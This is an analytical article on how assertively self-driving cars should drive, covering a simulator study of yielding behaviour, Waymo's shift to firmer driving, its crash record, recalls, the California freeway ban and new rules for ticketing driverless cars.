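The automated car had three versions, which looked identical. One never yielded, and another always slowed down and yielded. The third, responsive version used a neural network, trained on earlier encounters between human drivers, to judge from the other car's movements whether to go or keep slowing. Every driver met each version in four different layouts. In three of these, half the drivers had the right of way, and the automated car had it for the other half. In the fourth, priority was unclear.

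After each encounter, drivers rated how hesitant, relaxed and stressed they had felt. The responsive car did best overall. Drivers were 0.55 points more relaxed, 0.49 points less stressed and 0.39 points less hesitant with it than with the yielding car. The car that never yielded was the most stressful, but it caused no more hesitation than the responsive one.

Twelve drivers commented on the yielding car, and several said they had not known whether to go. It reminded one of meeting Waymos in San Francisco, where both cars would stop for up to 30 seconds until the driver gave up and went first. Of the 34 who commented on the car that never yielded, 20 called it aggressive and 15 reckless, though a few liked not having to decide.

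This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of yielding. Yang and colleagues describe the yielding car as creeping towards the junction at a slow, steady speed instead of stopping to wait. One driver took this for the "pushy" inching forward that impatient people do. Drivers may have disliked the creeping more than the yielding itself. A car that stopped well short of the junction would have tested yielding better.

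Broaddus and colleagues later analysed the same drives and counted who crossed first. The table leaves out the layout with no clear priority.

| Automated car | Driver went first when the car had the right of way | Driver went first when the driver had it |
|---|---|---|
| **Always yields** | 54 of 75 (72%) | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| **Responsive** | 34 of 75 (45%) | 52 of 75 (69%) |
| **Never yields** | 3 of 71 (4%) | 4 of 74 (5%) |

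The responsive car got its rightful turn in 55% of cases, compared with 28% for the yielding car. Much of this difference follows from the design, since the yielding car slowed down whatever the driver did, but it is still a useful measure of what a car loses by always yielding.

Few of the drivers who took the yielding car's turn probably knew they were doing so. When Yang and colleagues asked how people decide who goes, 46 of the 50 mentioned who arrives first and only four mentioned the legal rule of giving way to the right. The responsive car had learned from people like these, and it followed local custom more closely than the law. It went first in 31% of the encounters where the driver had the right of way, compared with 19% for the yielding car.

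Drivers also met each version only four times, in random order, and could not tell in advance which version they were meeting. So the study can't show whether they would have started testing the responsive car's limits, as drivers in the experiments by Sagheb and colleagues learned to do with an assertive car.

People may not all respond to firmness in the same way. In a merging study, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), five of 13 participants said they took the initiative when another vehicle's driving style seemed different. Seven said they held back, especially when the other vehicle seemed reckless.

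### Waymo stops being so polite

A car's caution also has drawbacks for its passengers. Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found robotaxis overly cautious and said that other vehicles cut them off. One said that drivers in Wuhan, China, won't necessarily yield. Another complained that a robotaxi might drive another kilometre to make a legal U-turn where a human taxi driver would turn round on the spot.

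Waymo decided that its cars had been too passive. Ludwick told Bindley in December 2025 that making them more assertive was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", because the city gets so busy. The aim was therefore to keep traffic moving and expand the service. Ludwick did not present the change as a way to deter people who push in, though it could have that effect.

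Some riders benefited. Jennifer Jeffries had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024 but used to avoid them for trips downtown, after once being stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. Jeffries now takes them there and thinks they drive as well as an Uber driver, perhaps better, although they sometimes pass alarmingly close to other cars.

People outside the cars were less pleased. When Marc Schreiber used a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, it began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front end. Sophia Yen was driving behind two Waymos when they changed lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. At a four-way stop with several lanes, one Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. In San Bruno, just south of the city, police stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. They spoke to an apologetic company representative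 through the car's speaker but had no way to issue a ticket.

Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents but argued that the rules of the road can conflict, as they do when a car is behind a stopped delivery truck. That is a fair defence of crossing a double yellow line to pass the truck, but not of the U-turn, because the car could have obeyed the sign by driving on.

These stories describe how the cars drove and how some people felt about it, but they don't show whether other drivers now push in less. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of cut-ins or stop-sign encounters before and after the change. The cut-in studies used Waymo recordings made several years before it. The nearest evidence is that people took the lead from Lyft's timid test cars more often than from Waymo's, but those cars came from different companies and drove in different cities.

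Waymo could answer the question from its own sensor data. Suppose human drivers who reach a four-way stop after a Waymo used to go ahead of it 20% of the time and now do so 18% of the time. About 6,000 encounters from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a fleet of several thousand cars probably meets that many drivers at stop signs in a day or two. Waymo would have to account for assertive cars being harder to get ahead of, whatever other drivers intend. It could do this by measuring how early those drivers start to slow down, before the Waymo has shown what it will do.

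### The crash record

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Per mile, the robotaxis had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, which makes their crash rates hard to compare with those of human drivers. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles. A 68% reduction implies a human rate of about 4 per million miles.

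| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| **Phoenix** | 76% lower |
| **Los Angeles** | 71% lower |
| **San Francisco** | 35% lower |
| **Austin** | 4% higher (small sample) |

The study gives no reason to link the modest result in San Francisco to passive driving, which Ludwick said did not suit the city. San Francisco is dense and hilly, and the cities may differ in many other ways that affect crashes.

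The study also cannot show whether firm driving is safer than cautious driving. Its data run from 2021 to 2024, so they probably describe mostly the older, more cautious Waymos. Robotaxis also never drive drunk, tired or distracted by a phone, so they would crash less than human drivers however readily they gave way. Waymos run into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers do, according to Streetsblog SF (2026), but this could be due to longer following distances, faster reactions or constant attention.

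Waymo's own later figures don't show that assertiveness has made its cars more dangerous. In December 2025, Bindley reported the company's claim of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. By the following autumn, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The two figures may use different definitions of a serious crash, and both probably include years of driving from before the change.

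Crashes are too rare for small effects to show up. At 1.3 crashes per million miles, Waymo would need to drive roughly 340 million miles in each driving style to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in the crash rate. Its software would change in many other ways over that distance.

The crash record is even weaker evidence about the rest of the traffic, because it counts only crashes that involve a Waymo. If drivers slowed down everywhere because of the robotaxis, the human crash rate would fall and Waymo's advantage would look smaller. If a driver got used to pushing in front of robotaxis and then hit a human-driven car that did not stop, the crash would raise the human crash rate and make Waymo look better.

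### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo suffered its most serious setback of 2026 on 11 November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The company's robotaxis had begun using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix the year before. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

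Three Waymo vehicles entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The attempt to pass a police roadblock came the next day, on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zones.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to fix software that could drive them into a closed construction zone and continue at speed, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). It began updating them within days, but eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. Citing the federal recall notice, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo sent out another update on 6 November, and that a few days later three cars drove into lanes that crews had closed off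 with cones.

On 19 November Waymo filed two further recalls, which Rivers reports apply to its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no final remedy, so for now it keeps the cars off freeways. The other covers junctions where a police officer or other official directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

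Neither the regulators nor Waymo blame the change of driving style for the attempt to overtake a police roadblock, though it looks like excessive assertiveness. The official complaint is that the software did not recognise closed lanes. Hogan instead sees a social failure. A person who has never seen a rolling roadblock still guesses that an officer weaving a patrol car across the lanes with its lights on wants everyone to stay behind.

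The incidents do expose a weakness in the idea of a cautious agent. Giving way when unsure only helps if the software detects that something is unusual. When a car's software mistakes a coned-off lane for an open one, nothing triggers its caution, and making the car yield more to other drivers would not have kept it out of the lane.

### Tickets for cars without drivers

When the San Bruno officers stopped the Waymo, California law let them cite only a human driver. The state has since closed that gap with AB 1777, a law that was due to take effect in July 2026, according to EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit*. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains that the rules implementing the law let police cite the company that owns the car.

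Companies must also answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Sierra Daily News reports that no automated vehicle may enter the area until the incident is over, and that a company whose cars do so may have its permit restricted or suspended.

Tickets should affect a fleet differently from a person. Suppose police catch one illegal U-turn in 1,000. Someone who makes one a week can expect a ticket about every 19 years and will probably not worry. A fleet that makes 1,000 a week can expect a ticket every week, and each ticket documents behavior that the company could correct in every car at once. The fines may be trivial for a large company, so the record of tickets and the threat to its permit probably matter more.

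Earlier proposals used a conditional strategy in which robotaxis penalised drivers who pushed in. Under these rules, the state penalises the robotaxi instead, so a company that wants assertive cars has a reason to look for legal ways to make them assertive.

### Fitting in or setting an example

Moran hopes robotaxis will get Americans to respect the speed limit, but that depends on the robotaxis obeying the rules themselves. A robotaxi that makes illegal U-turns to save time behaves like the drivers it might have influenced, and people who see this learn that even robotaxis don't always obey traffic signs.

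A Waymo that reaches a stop sign first and goes first keeps its place in traffic while following a rule that would be useful for other drivers to copy. The car in Pacific Heights that set off alongside its neighbour was just as assertive, but it went out of turn, and a four-way stop depends on drivers taking turns. The phrase "confidently assertive" covers both, but the first kind of assertiveness doesn't make Waymo a worse example for other drivers.

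The two are hard to separate when developers want a car to be familiar. The responsive car in the simulator made drivers more comfortable because it had learned from people, but what it learned included their idea of whose turn it was. If human drivers in a city routinely roll through stop signs, software that imitates them will learn to do the same unless something stops it. A separate check against traffic law, which Waymo says it uses, could do that, but the company still has to decide what the check should do when two rules conflict.

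A December 2025 recall shows how giving way can go wrong. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration why some of its robotaxis had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The software included features to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what others would do, it sometimes classified the robotaxi as being in the school bus's way, so the car moved off.

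Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses because their software put getting out of the way ahead of waiting for the bus. Nobody was hit, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations. It changed this priority in November 2025, though that may not have been enough. Claims Journal reports that federal investigators opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because cars were still passing stopped school buses, and that most of the violations had come after the change.

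Fitting in with other drivers would do the most harm if it extended to speed. None of the incidents Bindley describes involves breaking the speed limit, and a few weeks earlier Moran was still praising Waymo's cars for keeping to it. But the argument for crossing a double yellow line, that a car becomes a nuisance if it sticks to the rule, applies equally to a car doing 25 mph on a street where everyone else does 32. If Waymo accepted that argument for speed too, its cars would irritate fewer of the drivers behind them, but they would no longer slow those drivers down or set an example for newcomers.
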